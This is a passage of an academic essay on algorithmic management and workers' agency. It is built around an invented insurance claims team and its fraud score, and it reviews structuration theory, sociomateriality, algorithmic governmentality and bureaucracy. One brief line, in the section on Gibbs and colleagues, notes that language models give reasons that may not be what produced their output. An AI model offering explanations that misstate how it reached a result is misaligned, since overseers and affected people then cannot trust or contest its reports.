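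Barley later found evidence that the type of machine affected working relations. Leonardi and Barley report that radiologists had less hierarchical relations with technologists who ran CT and ultrasound than with those who ran older X-ray equipment. The newer machines required technologists to interpret images while making them, a skill that the American College of Radiology had long kept out of their training. But Leonardi and Barley also cite a study by Amy Edmondson and colleagues of sixteen hospitals that adopted a less invasive form of heart surgery. The most successful hospitals were those where surgeons, nurses and technicians began to work together less hierarchically, so the equipment alone did not determine the outcome.

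These studies suggest that introducing a system does not in itself reduce workers' agency. Suburban's technologists gained discretion from their scanner. However, a scanner is an easy case for the view that a technology's effects depend on how people use it, because it did not time the technologists or rank them against each other, as the claims software does with handlers.

### Orlikowski's change of mind

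Wanda Orlikowski, a management scholar at MIT, pointed out another limit of the scanner example. Barley had treated the scanner as physically fixed. That may be reasonable for a scanner, but not for software, which people keep altering while others use it. *The Duality of Technology* (Orlikowski, 1991) applied Giddens's account of structure to the technology itself. People make a technology, and it then becomes part of the rules and resources with which they and others act. Its designers build in knowledge about the work, resources for doing it and norms about how to do it. Users may follow, adapt or ignore these.

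Orlikowski concluded that technology can condition what people do but cannot determine it, because its users can always act otherwise. She conceded that many workers have little control over when or how they use a system, but attributed this to the institutions around the technology rather than to anything inherent in the artefact.

That is convincing if the insurer disciplines handlers who override too often, but less so for the menu of override reasons. Suppose the menu has no entry for a botched repair by the insurer's own contractor, perhaps because the designers did not think of it. No rule forbids the handler to give this reason, and she can type it in the note, but the monthly report counts only menu entries. People are responsible for the gap, as Orlikowski would insist, but it is still part of the artefact and would remain if the manager became more lenient.

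Orlikowski knew that design decisions can remain in effect after people have forgotten them. She recounts a case from the sociologist Brian Wynne, in which engineers in the 1970s designed a tunnel to carry water to Lancashire, where they expected industry and population to grow. They assumed that it would run continuously at full capacity. The growth did not happen, and the tunnel stood idle for weeks at a time, which allowed a large void to form and eventually caused a methane explosion that killed people. The operators did not know about the assumption, and the designers had left long before. Software bought from a vendor carries a similar risk, because its designers and users work in different organisations. The claims handlers cannot question an assumption about repeat customers if nobody has told them that the score contains it.

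By 2000 Orlikowski had come to think it was a mistake to start from structures built into a technology. *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* starts instead from the structures that people produce by using a technology repeatedly. For example, one office may treat a score of 84 as final, while another treats it only as a hint. Orlikowski called such a pattern of use a technology-in-practice. Colleagues learn it through shared training and stories, and they may eventually treat it as fixed, which can impede change.

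Critics who adopted this approach would have to say that the office had developed a way of using the software in which nobody questioned the score, rather than that the software had undermined the handlers' agency. The office could presumably develop another way of using it. This hopeful view is often correct, but it gives too little weight to differences in power. Leonardi and Barley object that researchers in this tradition attend so closely to users' improvisation that they tend to treat everybody as equals. A handler can work around the score for months, but the vendor can end the practice by removing a button. Orlikowski acknowledged that the approach had trouble with entrenched structures.

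People may lose something they valued even when they freely choose to use a technology. Ulrike Schultze and Orlikowski studied a firm that helped independent insurance agents find the best policies for their clients. The firm introduced an online system that let agents produce their own quotes. Nobody forced the agents to stop asking for advice, but Leonardi and Barley report that they then had less contact with the firm's representatives, who had also acted as their consultants, and so lost part of the benefit of working with the firm.

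### A system older than its users

Archer's argument that structure exists before the people who face it applies easily to software. Alistair Mutch argued in *Technology, Organization, and Structure* that her approach clarifies what a technology's material properties are and how its use connects with wider social conditions. It also allows researchers to ask how people's reflexivity matters where information technology is widespread. His example was data warehousing, which brings an organisation's records together in one store for analysis.

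Mutch recommended breaking a technology down into levels and features so that researchers can investigate what particular combinations do. "The software" that constrains the claims team includes a menu, a time target, a set of weightings and the old claims from which the vendor derived them. A handler who wants something changed has to know which of these is constraining her. The insurer's technicians could add a menu entry within days, and the manager could relax the target. Only the vendor can change the weightings. Nobody can change the old claims, although the vendor could replace them with better ones. Carrigan observes in *Some notes on Margaret Archer's theorising of digital technology* that Archer herself tended to write about "the internet" as if it were a single thing.

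Carrigan has also used her idea of conflation to criticise how people write about online platforms. *Human agency beyond platform structuralism and platform voluntarism* defines platform structuralism as the view that platforms mould their users' behaviour, so that users merely respond to the incentives around them. Platform voluntarism is the opposite view, that a platform is just a stage and users take up or ignore its incentives as they please. Carrigan thinks voluntarism is often a reaction to exaggerations in structuralism.

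He calls the first an exaggeration because platforms fit their interventions to individuals only statistically. A fraud score has the same weakness, since it compares the leaking ceiling with past claims by customers with similar records and includes nothing about the pipe joint. Any one score may therefore influence the handler only crudely, because the handler can see that it is wrong. Over ten thousand claims, though, the same scores could noticeably raise the number of investigations. Critics who look at the total and defenders who look at one handler may both be right about what they see.

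Carrigan also complains that both views leave out engineers, who developed platforms' features with some idea of who the users were and how to influence them. If a researcher studies only the users, those features look like facts of nature. At the vendor, for instance, an engineer may have decided that handlers were too generous and put "investigate" at the top of the screen. An explanation should include both the handler's choice and the engineer's.

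The case that technology constrains people is stronger at work than on the platforms Carrigan describes. He suggests that users often do not notice a platform's particular interventions, which is plausible for a recommended video but not for a nine-minute target linked to a bonus. People can also leave a social network more easily than a job.

Of the three accounts, this one gives the critics the most support, because an arrangement that people did not make can reduce what they are able to do. But it does not show that every such arrangement does so. Orlikowski stressed that technology both facilitates and constrains. For example, a score that exposes a ring of fraudsters lets a handler act on something she could never have found in her own queue. Critics have to establish a loss of agency for each feature by comparing what the team can do with it to what the team could do before.

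### Agency shared with things

Orlikowski moved further from her original position in *Sociomateriality* (2008), a review she wrote with Susan Scott. They examined 2,027 articles published in four leading management journals between 1997 and 2006, and found that only 100 dealt directly with technology. They also thought that existing research wrongly treated people and technology as separate things that then came into contact, whether it studied the impact of technology on people or their influence on each other.

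They called the alternative sociomateriality, meaning that the social and the technical are inseparable in practice. They illustrated it with an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who asked readers to imagine explaining a battle by describing first a group of naked soldiers, then a heap of tanks, uniforms and paperwork, and finally the relation between them. Soldiers without equipment are not yet an army. On this view, the handler, the old files, the score, the menu and the clock together decide about the leaking ceiling. Without the files, the handler could not make the same decision.

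Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, distinguished people from technology but described a shared capacity to act, which they called conjoined agency. Their classification depends on whether people or technology develop the procedure and select the action. The examples from the claims team are invented.

| Form of conjoined agency | Who develops the procedure | Who selects the action | Example |
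|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | A handler adds up repair costs in a spreadsheet |
| Arresting | People | Technology | Software rejects late claims under a rule that staff wrote |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A handler decides after seeing a score that software learned from old claims |
| Automating | Technology | Technology | Software learns its own criteria and pays or refuses |

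The claims team belongs in the third row. But a handler who accepts every proposal to save time is closer to the fourth row than the third, even though she would still be in the third according to the insurer's description of the process.

Others have asked whether machines are agents in Giddens's sense. Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiating Agency and Control*, argue that his theory should cover machine as well as human agency, and that people and machines negotiate control. A system that collects data about drivers and adjusts its instructions has something like practical consciousness, the knowledge of how to do things. Gibbs and colleagues denied that such systems had discursive consciousness, because they could not give their reasons. Language models have since made that contrast harder to draw because they readily produce reasons when asked, though those reasons may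 not be what led to the output.

### If agency was never only human

These ideas challenge the critics' case more seriously than the hospital studies do. Before the insurer bought its software, handlers never decided claims alone, but relied on files, a manual, a telephone and whoever sat at the next desk. The insurer has replaced some parts of this arrangement with others, so the critics seem to be lamenting the loss of an independent human agency that never existed, and a software vendor could cite Latour against them.

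But a person can lose agency even if she only ever had it in combination with other people and things. Comparing what she can do under two arrangements is enough to show the loss. The handler could trace three leaks to one joint when she had the old files and half an hour, but she usually cannot with a score and nine minutes. Both arrangements combine people and things, but under the first she is better able to find out what happened.

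The people and technologies in an arrangement also differ in what they are answerable for and what they stand to lose. In Latour's battle, soldiers and tanks may be inseparable as a fighting force, but only the soldiers can desert, stand trial or mourn the dead. A wrong refusal may leave a customer living under a wet ceiling and cost the handler her bonus, but the score has no stake in either result. If an organisation spreads decisions across people and software so thinly that nobody answers for them, those who bear the consequences cannot hold anyone to account, and calling the decisions "distributed" does not change that.

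Power to revise goals is just as uneven, and here the more important division is between people. Although they all depend on technology for what they do, the board can decide that fair treatment matters more than speed, the manager can perhaps adjust the target, and the handlers can only ask for changes.

Some critics of sociomateriality add that fusing people and technology makes explanations less precise. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)*, report this objection and try to answer it by treating people, information technology and structure as separate in analysis but inseparable in reality. This position is more modest than it sounds, but it is useful in practice. An insurer that finds too many wrong refusals has to distinguish people, technology and structure to decide whether to retrain its handlers, correct the score or renegotiate the contract.

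### Structure that someone can change overnight

Most of these theories developed around technologies that stayed roughly the same from day to day and treated their users alike. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) examines systems that change from day to day and treat users differently. He calls them algorithmic intermediaries, meaning computing systems that people use to communicate or deal with one another, and that monitor and alter these relations as they happen.

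Lazar's definition covers the software that managers use to monitor warehouse workers, so it should also cover the claims team's queue and the manager's screen. It excludes systems that only inform a human decision, such as the predictions that judges consult about bail. The fraud score on its own probably falls outside the definition, but the insurer has connected the score to the queue.

Intermediaries give power to the people who design or deploy them. They can also give some users power over others, as the manager's screen does, and over time they change wider social structures. Lazar contrasts this power with that of law, which he says governs people as banks govern a river. People can still break a law and risk the penalty, but an intermediary helps to constitute the relation itself, so people can refuse only where its designers have made refusal possible. A handler who could disobey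 the paper manual, for example, can override the system only if it has an override button.

Lazar's main claim is that algorithmic intermediaries reach as many people as a social structure does and also adjust to individuals, in pursuit of the goals of whoever runs them. Structures such as language and custom shape what people can do on a huge scale, but no individual controls them and they change slowly. A human go-between, such as Iago in *Othello*, can adapt his methods to each person but manages only a few relationships at once. As an example of how quickly an algorithmic intermediary can change, Lazar cites Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that it spread less politically divisive material.

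In Archer's example of French schools, most reforms had to pass through national politics, whereas a vendor could change the weighting of earlier claims for all its clients overnight. This helps the handlers in one respect, because algorithmic power has identifiable owners who can be held responsible. People who object to a language or a custom can seldom name anyone who could change it.

It also makes the handlers' knowledge less reliable. Part of their skill is knowing which proposals to distrust, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete without anyone telling them. If the software also adapts to each handler, two colleagues who receive different proposals for similar leaks may be unable to tell whether the difference comes from the claims or from the software's records of them. They would then find it harder to turn private doubts into a shared complaint.

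Usually, when Lazar says that an intermediary exercises power, he means that its designers or owners do so through it. He makes an exception where a system's decisions materially affect people in ways that those who built or deployed it could not foresee and control. He gives the example of Claude, a language model that the company Anthropic trained on a written set of principles. The principles in the first version overlapped and conflicted, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that such a model exercises power over its users alongside the company, but he does not infer that it is morally responsible.

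### When the system starts the work

A 2026 call for papers in the journal *Organization Science* distinguishes analytic, generative and agentic AI. In the claims team, analytic AI would produce the fraud score, and generative AI might draft a letter to the customer. An agentic system could open the claim, request the plumber's report, compare it with earlier files and prepare a refusal before a handler had looked at it. The handler now begins the work by opening a claim and reading its score, but she would no longer do so with an agentic system.

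Such a system may consist of several agents. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, describes collectives in which one agent plans a task, another carries it out and a third reviews the result. The plan shapes all the later work, and the person who receives the result may be unable to see how the agents were organised. Liu warns against treating these collectives as human teams. A reviewing agent reviews because of its prompts, permissions and validation rules, and it has no professional reputation to protect. Agents also lose information when they pass work to one another, treat summaries as authoritative and repeat each other's errors.

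Liu's evidence comes from a simulation of 8,000 tasks with seven ways of organising agents, and from runs with real language models on work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, while arrangements did better when they kept information in a shared form that people could inspect. Liu presents these results as evidence about mechanisms, not as an estimate of how agentic systems generally perform. Such a handover could realistically harm the customer with the leaking ceiling. The first agent might find the contractor's failed repairs but pass on only "three claims in two years", and the reviewing agent would then correctly confirm that the refusal matched the summary.

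Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think that companies may have an incentive to encourage people to say that the AI decided in such a case, because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque model. In their view, agency emerges from social interactions rather than residing in an individual human or machine. It is inseparable from accountability, and its status can vary with the observer and the legal setting. This view is relational, like Latour's, but it makes accountability for an action part of agency, so a vendor cannot use it to avoid responsibility.

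People can still be accountable for decisions they cannot affect. Paul Leonardi's essay *Homo agenticus in the age of agentic AI* (2025) uses the phrase "circulation of responsibility", and in an insurer responsibility could easily end up with the person who has the least power. Liu expects people to remain accountable for what agents produce, as lawyers are for their advice. If the insurer makes the handler sign each refusal, she is accountable for it whether or not she could have known about the pipe joint. To examine the decision, she would need the agents' record of what they found and discarded, enough time to read it and the authority to stop the letter.

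## How systems settle choices before anyone reflects

A handler who signs a refusal prepared by software agents reaches the claim after most of what matters has happened. Her position illustrates Premise 2, which is that algorithmic infrastructures settle what people see, what they may choose and what others judge them by before anyone at work has examined any of it.

A system can settle a choice before people think about it by removing options, ordering what they attend to, fixing how good work is measured, or acting too fast for anyone to consider the decision. Some of these do more damage than others. A claims handler who loses her override button at least knows it is gone, but if the queue keeps the most troubling claims away from her, she may never find out.

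*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms. It adopts Richard Edwards's idea, from the 1970s, that workplace control consists of direction, evaluation and discipline, and identifies two algorithmic mechanisms for each. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Workers resist, often by working around the system. Many of the examples come from ride-hailing and freelance platforms, which usually treat workers as independent contractors, so they are an imperfect guide to an insurer's office.

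### Removing options and ordering attention

Restricting means showing people only certain information or allowing them only certain actions. In one hospital pharmacy, assistants used a robot to restock the stores, and an algorithm limited their loading requests in real time to favour patients waiting for prescriptions. This made the assistants' work more intense, but they could presumably notice the restriction and ask whether shorter waits justified it.

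Uber restricted information instead. Drivers could choose whether to accept a trip, but they had to decide before they learned where the passenger was going, which made it hard to judge whether the trip would pay. They did know what information was missing. The claims team's menu of override reasons is worse in this respect, because a new handler who has never seen an entry for botched repairs has no reason to think one is missing.

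Recommending means prompting people towards the decisions that a system's designer prefers. Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages needed attention first. It found that messages containing the word "ibuprofen" were sixteen times more likely to signal a need for emergency help than those containing "suicide". Once the software gave such messages priority, the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

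The software had settled the order of the queue before any volunteer thought about it, but it is hard to see what the volunteers lost. Messages have to be taken in some order, and taking them as they arrived would have left people in danger waiting longer. The volunteers could also understand the finding about ibuprofen once someone told them, and could question it if it stopped working.

Salespeople at a telecommunications company received sales advice from a model, but they could not see what the advice was based on, and it often contradicted their own judgement about which customers to approach. Their pay depended on commission, so bad advice cost them money. They followed the recommendations only for show, and the company eventually fired many of them.

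These salespeople clearly did reflect, since they compared the advice with what they knew and concluded that it was poor. But they had no way to make their conclusion count, because they could not argue against reasons that nobody would show them. Premise 2 describes their case badly because it places the damage before reflection, and much of it came after.

### Fixing what counts as good work

The next two mechanisms produce the evidence employers use to judge people. Recording means collecting detailed data about work, often as it happens. Kellogg and colleagues describe a warehouse where a handheld scanner recorded when workers were late or searched the wrong bin. A program turned these events into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low. Employers have a strong incentive to measure work this closely. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving one minute per driver per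 day would be worth almost $15 million a year.

Rating condenses evidence about a person into a judgement. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score, which combined managers', colleagues' and clients' opinions of the contractor's work, skills and personality with data on budgets and deadlines. Contractors with high scores got better access to further projects. Someone had already decided how much personality should count relative to meeting deadlines, but the score did not show that decision.

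Rewarding attaches benefits to the behaviour that a system measures. One employer turned sales into a basketball game, in which a warm lead counted as a "layup" and a cold call as a "jump shot", and displayed the score on large screens around the office. A salesperson trying to catch up in the game is probably not considering whether the customer needs the product. Kellogg and colleagues worry that such games may weaken people's capacity to set moral and practical limits to their own work.

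Measures also affect unmeasured work. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2021) report in *Algorithms as work designers* that some workers "work for data", concentrating on monitored tasks and avoiding the rest. This can reduce both the variety of their work and their freedom to choose how to do it. In the claims team, reading old files is the unmeasured task. The target does not forbid it, but the time a handler spends on it counts against her nine minutes.

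Parent-Rocheleau and Parker argue that these effects are not inevitable. In their model, the outcome depends on how transparent and fair the system is and how much influence workers have over it. They also note that most of the empirical research was on gig work. A study of a digital marketing agency, which Kellogg and colleagues cite, supports their argument. Managers there softened algorithmic evaluation by attending to their relationships with the employees whose work the software recorded, which reduced stress and encouraged learning.

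For an organisation as a whole, fixing the measures seems to me the most serious way to pre-empt reflection, because measures also limit later objections.

 

A handler who says the target harms customers will be asked for figures, and the only ones available are those the software already collects. The software can show how many claims took longer than nine minutes, but not how many repairs the contractor botched.

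### Acting before anyone can consider

Replacing means quickly or automatically removing workers and substituting others. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but won no projects. Ride-hailing companies deactivated drivers whose average rating or acceptance rate fell too low. Any reflection then happens after the removal, through an appeal, if the company allows one.

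Speed also matters in smaller decisions, such as whether to take another ride. Uber and Lyft assigned drivers their next trip before the current one had ended. Drivers could pause this feature, but it restarted once they logged back in and accepted another ride. They therefore had to decide whether to keep working while still driving a passenger.

Fast systems can also help people think, because software can report a mistake the same day, whereas a worker might previously have heard about it months later at an appraisal. A handler who learns at four o'clock that she misread a policy at two can still remember why. Whether she learns from this depends on whether she can pause her queue of work to think about it.

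Reflexive control is compatible with fast automated decisions if people regularly review the rules that produce them. A bank's staff cannot deliberate over every card payment that its software blocks in a fraction of a second, but they can examine the rule beforehand, check a sample of blocked payments and change the rule.

### Steering people without asking them

The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns make a far more sweeping claim. They start from Michel Foucault's concept of governmentality, which covers how institutions shape the way people conduct themselves. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), they argue that algorithmic government shapes conduct through data profiles and bypasses people's reflection at each of three stages.

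In the first stage, organisations collect huge amounts of data and store it by default, often before anyone knows how it will be used. People mostly leave this data behind rather than hand it over, because each piece seems too trivial to protect. In the second stage, software finds correlations in the data without anyone having to propose a hypothesis. The results look objective because nobody appears to have asserted them. In the third stage, organisations use the resulting profiles to predict what individuals will do, without having asked them at any stage to explain themselves. Organisations also increasingly change people's surroundings to make unwanted behaviour less likely.

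Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with a flight from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller sees a price of €180, looks elsewhere for half an hour and returns to find that it has risen by €50. The airline's site has classified her as a captive customer, and the increase alarms her into buying before she has thought about it. If she switches to another computer, she sees the original price again. Rouvroy and Berns neither name the airline nor document the case, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

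Their remark about insurance is more telling because it suggests how an accurate price could conceal a political choice about who should pay for misfortune. A price that tracked each customer's risk exactly might look as accurate as possible, but it would end the sharing of risk that insurance exists to provide.

Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, contrasts this form of government with law. People can break a law, though they risk punishment, and at trial they must give an account of what they did. Courts are slow and inefficient, but Rouvroy thinks their delays are valuable because they give people a time and place to contest a norm. Profiling "bypasses consciousness and reflexivity" and works through alerts and reflexes.

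The theory fits the customer with the leaking ceiling fairly well. Her score rose because of two earlier claims, nobody asked her about the pipe joint, and she may not know that the score exists. It fits the handler badly, because the software prompts her for decisions all day and records her reasons, and the insurer wants her name on the result. Rouvroy suggests that profiling may reduce the pressure to conform that visible surveillance creates, because people cannot adjust to norms they cannot see. At work the reverse is common. Kellogg and colleagues report that employees who feel constantly watched start to police their own behaviour.

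Rouvroy also concedes that data mining leaves people's reflexive capabilities "untouched" and only directs attention away from them. Rouvroy and Berns deny that people are wholly controlled by their devices. Given these concessions, the theory shows that institutions can govern people regardless of whether they reflect, but not that people become unable to reflect. An organisation could correct this by asking people for their own account before acting on their profiles.

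*Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* bases a related objection on Foucault's own work, in which power acts on people who remain able to act.

*Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* also shows what reflection on a profile may require. For the study, 47 master's students each requested their personal data in 2020 from a platform such as Netflix or TikTok, explored it and kept a structured diary. The exercise led them to think about the platforms' power over them and what they would need to counter it. But they were taking a course on the subject, had the researchers' guidance and spread the work over three months, advantages that most employees don't have.

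The legal scholar Karen Yeung describes a subtler kind of steering. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. The usual example is putting the salad in front of the lasagne. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) argues that nudges based on big data are much more powerful because they are networked, pervasive and continuously updated. Uber came close to this when it prompted drivers to go home after three passengers in a row had reported feeling unsafe.

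Much of the claims software does not nudge anyone in this sense. A target that affects a bonus is an ordinary economic incentive, and a missing menu entry removes an option. Putting "investigate" at the top of the screen is a nudge, and it would become a hypernudge if the software rearranged the screen for each handler according to what had influenced that handler before. Yeung's critique rests on liberal principles and individual rights, so experiments would be needed to find out how strongly such a screen would sway handlers.

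### Numbers in place of reasons

In *Anormative Black Boxes* (2019), a chapter on artificial intelligence and health policy, Ismael Al-Amoudi and John Latsis argue that when a person does object, opaque systems can silence their moral reasons because the systems offer none of their own. In *The politics of post-human technologies*, Al-Amoudi (2023) warns of a slide towards a society in which computers routinely silence human moral arguments.

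If the claims manager refuses to pay for the ceiling, for example, a handler can ask why. If the manager answers that people who claim often deserve suspicion, the handler can reply that this customer claimed often because the insurer's contractor failed her. The manager then has to defend the principle or make an exception. A score of 84 gives the handler no principle to contradict. She can say that the result is unfair, but her complaint may sound like a mere feeling compared with a measurement.

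Opacity is only part of the trouble. People fall silent because an organisation is willing to accept a number where it would once have demanded a reason. Even if the vendor published every weighting and the handler could see that two earlier claims had added thirty points, she still would not know why a customer should wait weeks for money because of them. Only the insurer can justify that. Conversely, an opaque score need not silence anyone if the insurer has to justify each refusal on grounds it is prepared to defend.

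A language model could now write the customer a fluent explanation, which would give her something to dispute. But if nobody at the insurer had relied on that explanation, refuting it might change nothing. Al-Amoudi's proposed remedies rightly concern institutions more than software. They include watchdogs, protection for people who refuse to share their data, and agreed ways to resolve conflicts between a machine's classification and a person's judgement.

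### What colleagues can say to one another

A handler with a doubt usually discusses it with somebody else first. The French sociologist Emmanuel Lazega studies the conditions under which such conversations continue to happen. In *The social struggle between collegiality and bureaucracy*, Carrigan explains that Lazega distinguishes two forms of organisation that coexist in the same workplace. Bureaucracy relies on hierarchy, impersonal relations and routine, while collegiality relies on people who recognise one another as autonomous and need to reach agreement before doing anything non-routine.

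Bureaucracies need some collegiality because routine cannot deal with unusual problems. They therefore tolerate what Lazega calls pockets of collegiality, but distrust them because people who can agree on a solution can also agree to resist. According to Al-Amoudi, Lazega also claims that pervasive monitoring, strengthened by AI and big data, is eliminating the pockets in which lower-ranked employees discuss orders and sometimes oppose them.

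The evidence for this is thin. Al-Amoudi says that Lazega based the claim on an empirical study, but does not say whom Lazega studied or how he established that monitoring caused the decline. Lazega's best-known fieldwork, on the partners and associates of an American law firm, shows how colleagues govern one another but does not examine the effects of monitoring by software. Al-Amoudi and Lazega (2019) are also more cautious in *Introduction*, which opens a volume on these technologies. They ask whether people use smart machines to build societies that corrode solidarity.

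Other research makes the claim plausible. Kellogg and colleagues note that managers used to find conversation and collaboration hard to control, and factory workers often used them to contest managers' goals. Some employers now analyse the sentiment of team chats or map who talks to whom, partly to spot communication that may threaten the company. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers appeared to one another as strings of letters and numbers, and the interface prevented them from communicating. Employers can also use software to bring workers together. LeadGenius, another platform, gave its workers chat tools and paid team leaders to answer their questions.

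They can also isolate people without any software. Carrigan cites Christy Kulz's study of Dreamfields, an English school whose designers deliberately left out a staff room. A senior member of staff called such rooms "a breeding ground for negativity". One teacher thought the omission very clever, because people still moaned, but they moaned less when fewer of them were together.

Monitoring, unlike the lack of a staff room, still lets people meet, but managers may be able to find out what they said. If the claims team's chat software flagged negative messages, the handlers who were comparing botched repairs might stop writing about them. They could phone one another instead, but twelve people cannot easily build a shared file of cases that way. The loss would be hard to notice because no one would have refused them anything.

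### Paper forms, checklists and traffic lights

Paper manuals also settle choices in advance, so the critics still have to show what software adds. In the early twentieth century, Max Weber described bureaucracy as administration by trained officials who have fixed duties, answer to a hierarchy, keep written files and apply general rules regardless of whom they are dealing with. These officials do not decide afresh what matters in each case.

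The boxes on a paper claim form limit what a customer can report, and their order directs the clerk's attention. Whatever has no box tends to be left out of the statistics. But the form looks the same to everyone who uses it, and anyone can read its questions. A customer can also write "your plumber caused this" in the margin, where the next clerk will see it.

A surgical checklist interferes more directly with skilled people. The World Health Organization's version requires a surgical team to pause before the first incision and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure aloud. The surgeon does not choose when to stop, but the rule exists to make people think, and it gives a nurse who has noticed something a chance to speak. An insurer could use software in the same way, for instance by prompting staff, before they refuse any claim, to check whether the company's own contractor had worked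 on the damaged part.

Drivers stop at a traffic light without being given reasons or time for debate, but hardly anyone feels it takes away their agency. Red means the same for every driver, and residents who think a crossing is dangerous know roughly whom to ask for a longer green signal. The light would be more troubling if it kept some drivers waiting longer because of a score based on their past journeys, and nobody at the city council could explain the score.

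These cases show that advance decisions, speed and silence are not enough to undermine control, so if algorithmic systems do undermine it, they must differ from older systems in some other way. Kellogg and colleagues list five ways in which algorithmic control differs from older forms: it can cover more of what people do, respond instantly, draw on information from customers and other outsiders, work in hidden ways, and remove the human manager from a decision. Stark and Vanden Broeck (2024), in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, add that algorithmic control need not have a bureaucracy's chain of supervision. In a hierarchy, the people who judge subordinates are judged by their own superiors, whereas a platform's customers can rate a worker without answering to anyone for the rating.

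Hidden workings are an old complaint. Weber thought that bureaucracies tended to keep their knowledge and intentions secret, and Kellogg and colleagues leave open whether published rules improved workers' rights. Removing managers is a larger change, because even a rigid office usually had someone who could hear an unusual case and make an exception.

The most important change for reflexive control is probably in the rules. Weber's officials applied rules that were general, fairly stable and possible to learn. The systems Lazar describes can change overnight and treat colleagues differently, so people have much less of a common rule to discuss. The claims team's nine-minute target is a rule of the older kind, which a factory worker in 1920 would have recognised.

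### Rules that protect people

Formal systems can also free people from their superiors' favouritism. Before the insurer installed the queue, its manager might have given the easy claims to her friends and the angry customers to whoever had annoyed her. The queue treats all twelve handlers alike, so she can no longer do this. Employees whose supervisor dislikes them can take comfort in the impersonality Weber described, even though it seems cold to a customer with an unusual case.

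Research on online work supports this defence. Kellogg and colleagues cite a finding that clients on freelance platforms at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries, but that data on their work quality later helped those workers overcome the prejudice. They also cite a study of disputes in which employers who relied on personal relationships sometimes followed due process less closely than those who used algorithmic procedures, so a workplace with plenty of informal conversation may still treat people unfairly.

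Paul Adler and Bryan Borys tried to explain why people welcome some formal procedures and resent others. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), they called formalisation coercive when it is meant to force effort and compliance out of reluctant employees, and enabling when it helps employees master their work. They identified four features that distinguish an enabling procedure, and the claims software does badly on all of them:

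- **Repair.** Users can fix or improve the procedure when it fails. The handlers cannot, because only the vendor may change the weightings.
- **Internal transparency.** Users can see how the procedure works and why it has the form it does. The handlers see a score, but no explanation of it.
- **Global transparency.** Users can see how their own task fits into the wider process. Each handler sees her own queue, and the repairs department's failures reach her only as separate claims.
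- **Flexibility.** Users may depart from the procedure when they judge it necessary. The override button allows this, but the clock penalises it.

None of these failings follows from the use of an algorithm, since a paper manual could have them all. The distinction therefore supports defenders of software against a general charge, while giving critics a precise complaint about this system. The distinction is limited, however, because handlers could fully understand and skilfully operate a system whose purpose they thought wrong. Even an enabling procedure may only help people pursue goals that somebody else has chosen, and reflexive control includes the ability to question those goals.

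Premise 2 is therefore true of nearly every organisation if it means only that systems settle choices in advance. It becomes a serious criticism when people cannot find out what a system has settled, or when they can find out but have no common rule to discuss and nobody who can reopen the choice. The fraud score fits that description. The nine-minute target may cause more daily misery, but every handler knows what it is and the manager can relax it.

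## What workers can still do under algorithmic management

Workers who are not told what a system has decided often try to work it out. They share theories about its rules, feed it misleading data, avoid the jobs it steers them towards and sometimes stop work together. Kellogg and colleagues call these tactics algoactivism. The tactics are the main evidence against the claim that algorithmic management overrides agency, since people who get around a system are acting and could have acted otherwise.

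What this evidence shows depends on whether workers gain room to manoeuvre or power over the rules. Workers have room to manoeuvre if they can pursue their own aims within a system's rules or in the gaps between them, as when a handler finds a way to stop the nine-minute clock. They have power over the rules if they can, usually with others, get a rule withdrawn or a measure rewritten, for example by getting the nine-minute target raised to fifteen. Giddens's dialectic of control suggests that workers will have some room to manoeuvre almost everywhere, but reflexive control requires power over the rules.

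This power should leave traces, such as a rule that an employer dropped or a metric it renegotiated because workers objected. The employer should not be able to quietly reverse the change, and workers must have wanted it. If the handlers' trick with the clock leads the vendor to close the loophole, they have caused a rule change that nobody on the team wanted.

### Tricks, shortcuts and blocked buyers

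In 1954 the sociologist Donald Roy described how factory workers gamed the system, keeping up their own counter-system for "making out" while managers tried to narrow their freedom on the shop floor. Alasoini, Immonen and colleagues (2023), in *Platform workers and digital agency*, looked for the same behaviour in Finland. They interviewed 10 food couriers, 15 freelancers on a global marketplace for skilled work, and 7 interim managers who found assignments through a small Finnish platform.

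The interviews contained 488 episodes in which people questioned how things worked, acted to change their situation or proposed improvements. Questioning made up 49% of the couriers' episodes and action 31%. Action made up 47% of the freelancers' episodes and 53% of the interim managers'. Alasoini and colleagues think couriers struggle to do more than complain because their work is highly standardised and they do not know how the software allocates it. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because they count what people talked about, and "action" includes working faster to earn a better ranking.

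One courier platform imposes a break on anyone who refuses three offers in a row, but couriers found a way around this. A courier who receives an unwelcome order can request a five-minute break, wait for the order to go away and then end the break at once. On the freelance marketplace, one person persuaded a friend to hire them through the site, giving up 20% of the payment to gain a rating. Others took clients off the platform to avoid its fee. Alasoini and colleagues describe making out as resistance within a system rather than resistance to it. The courier's break is a good example, because it spares one person one delivery but leaves the rule about three refusals unchanged.

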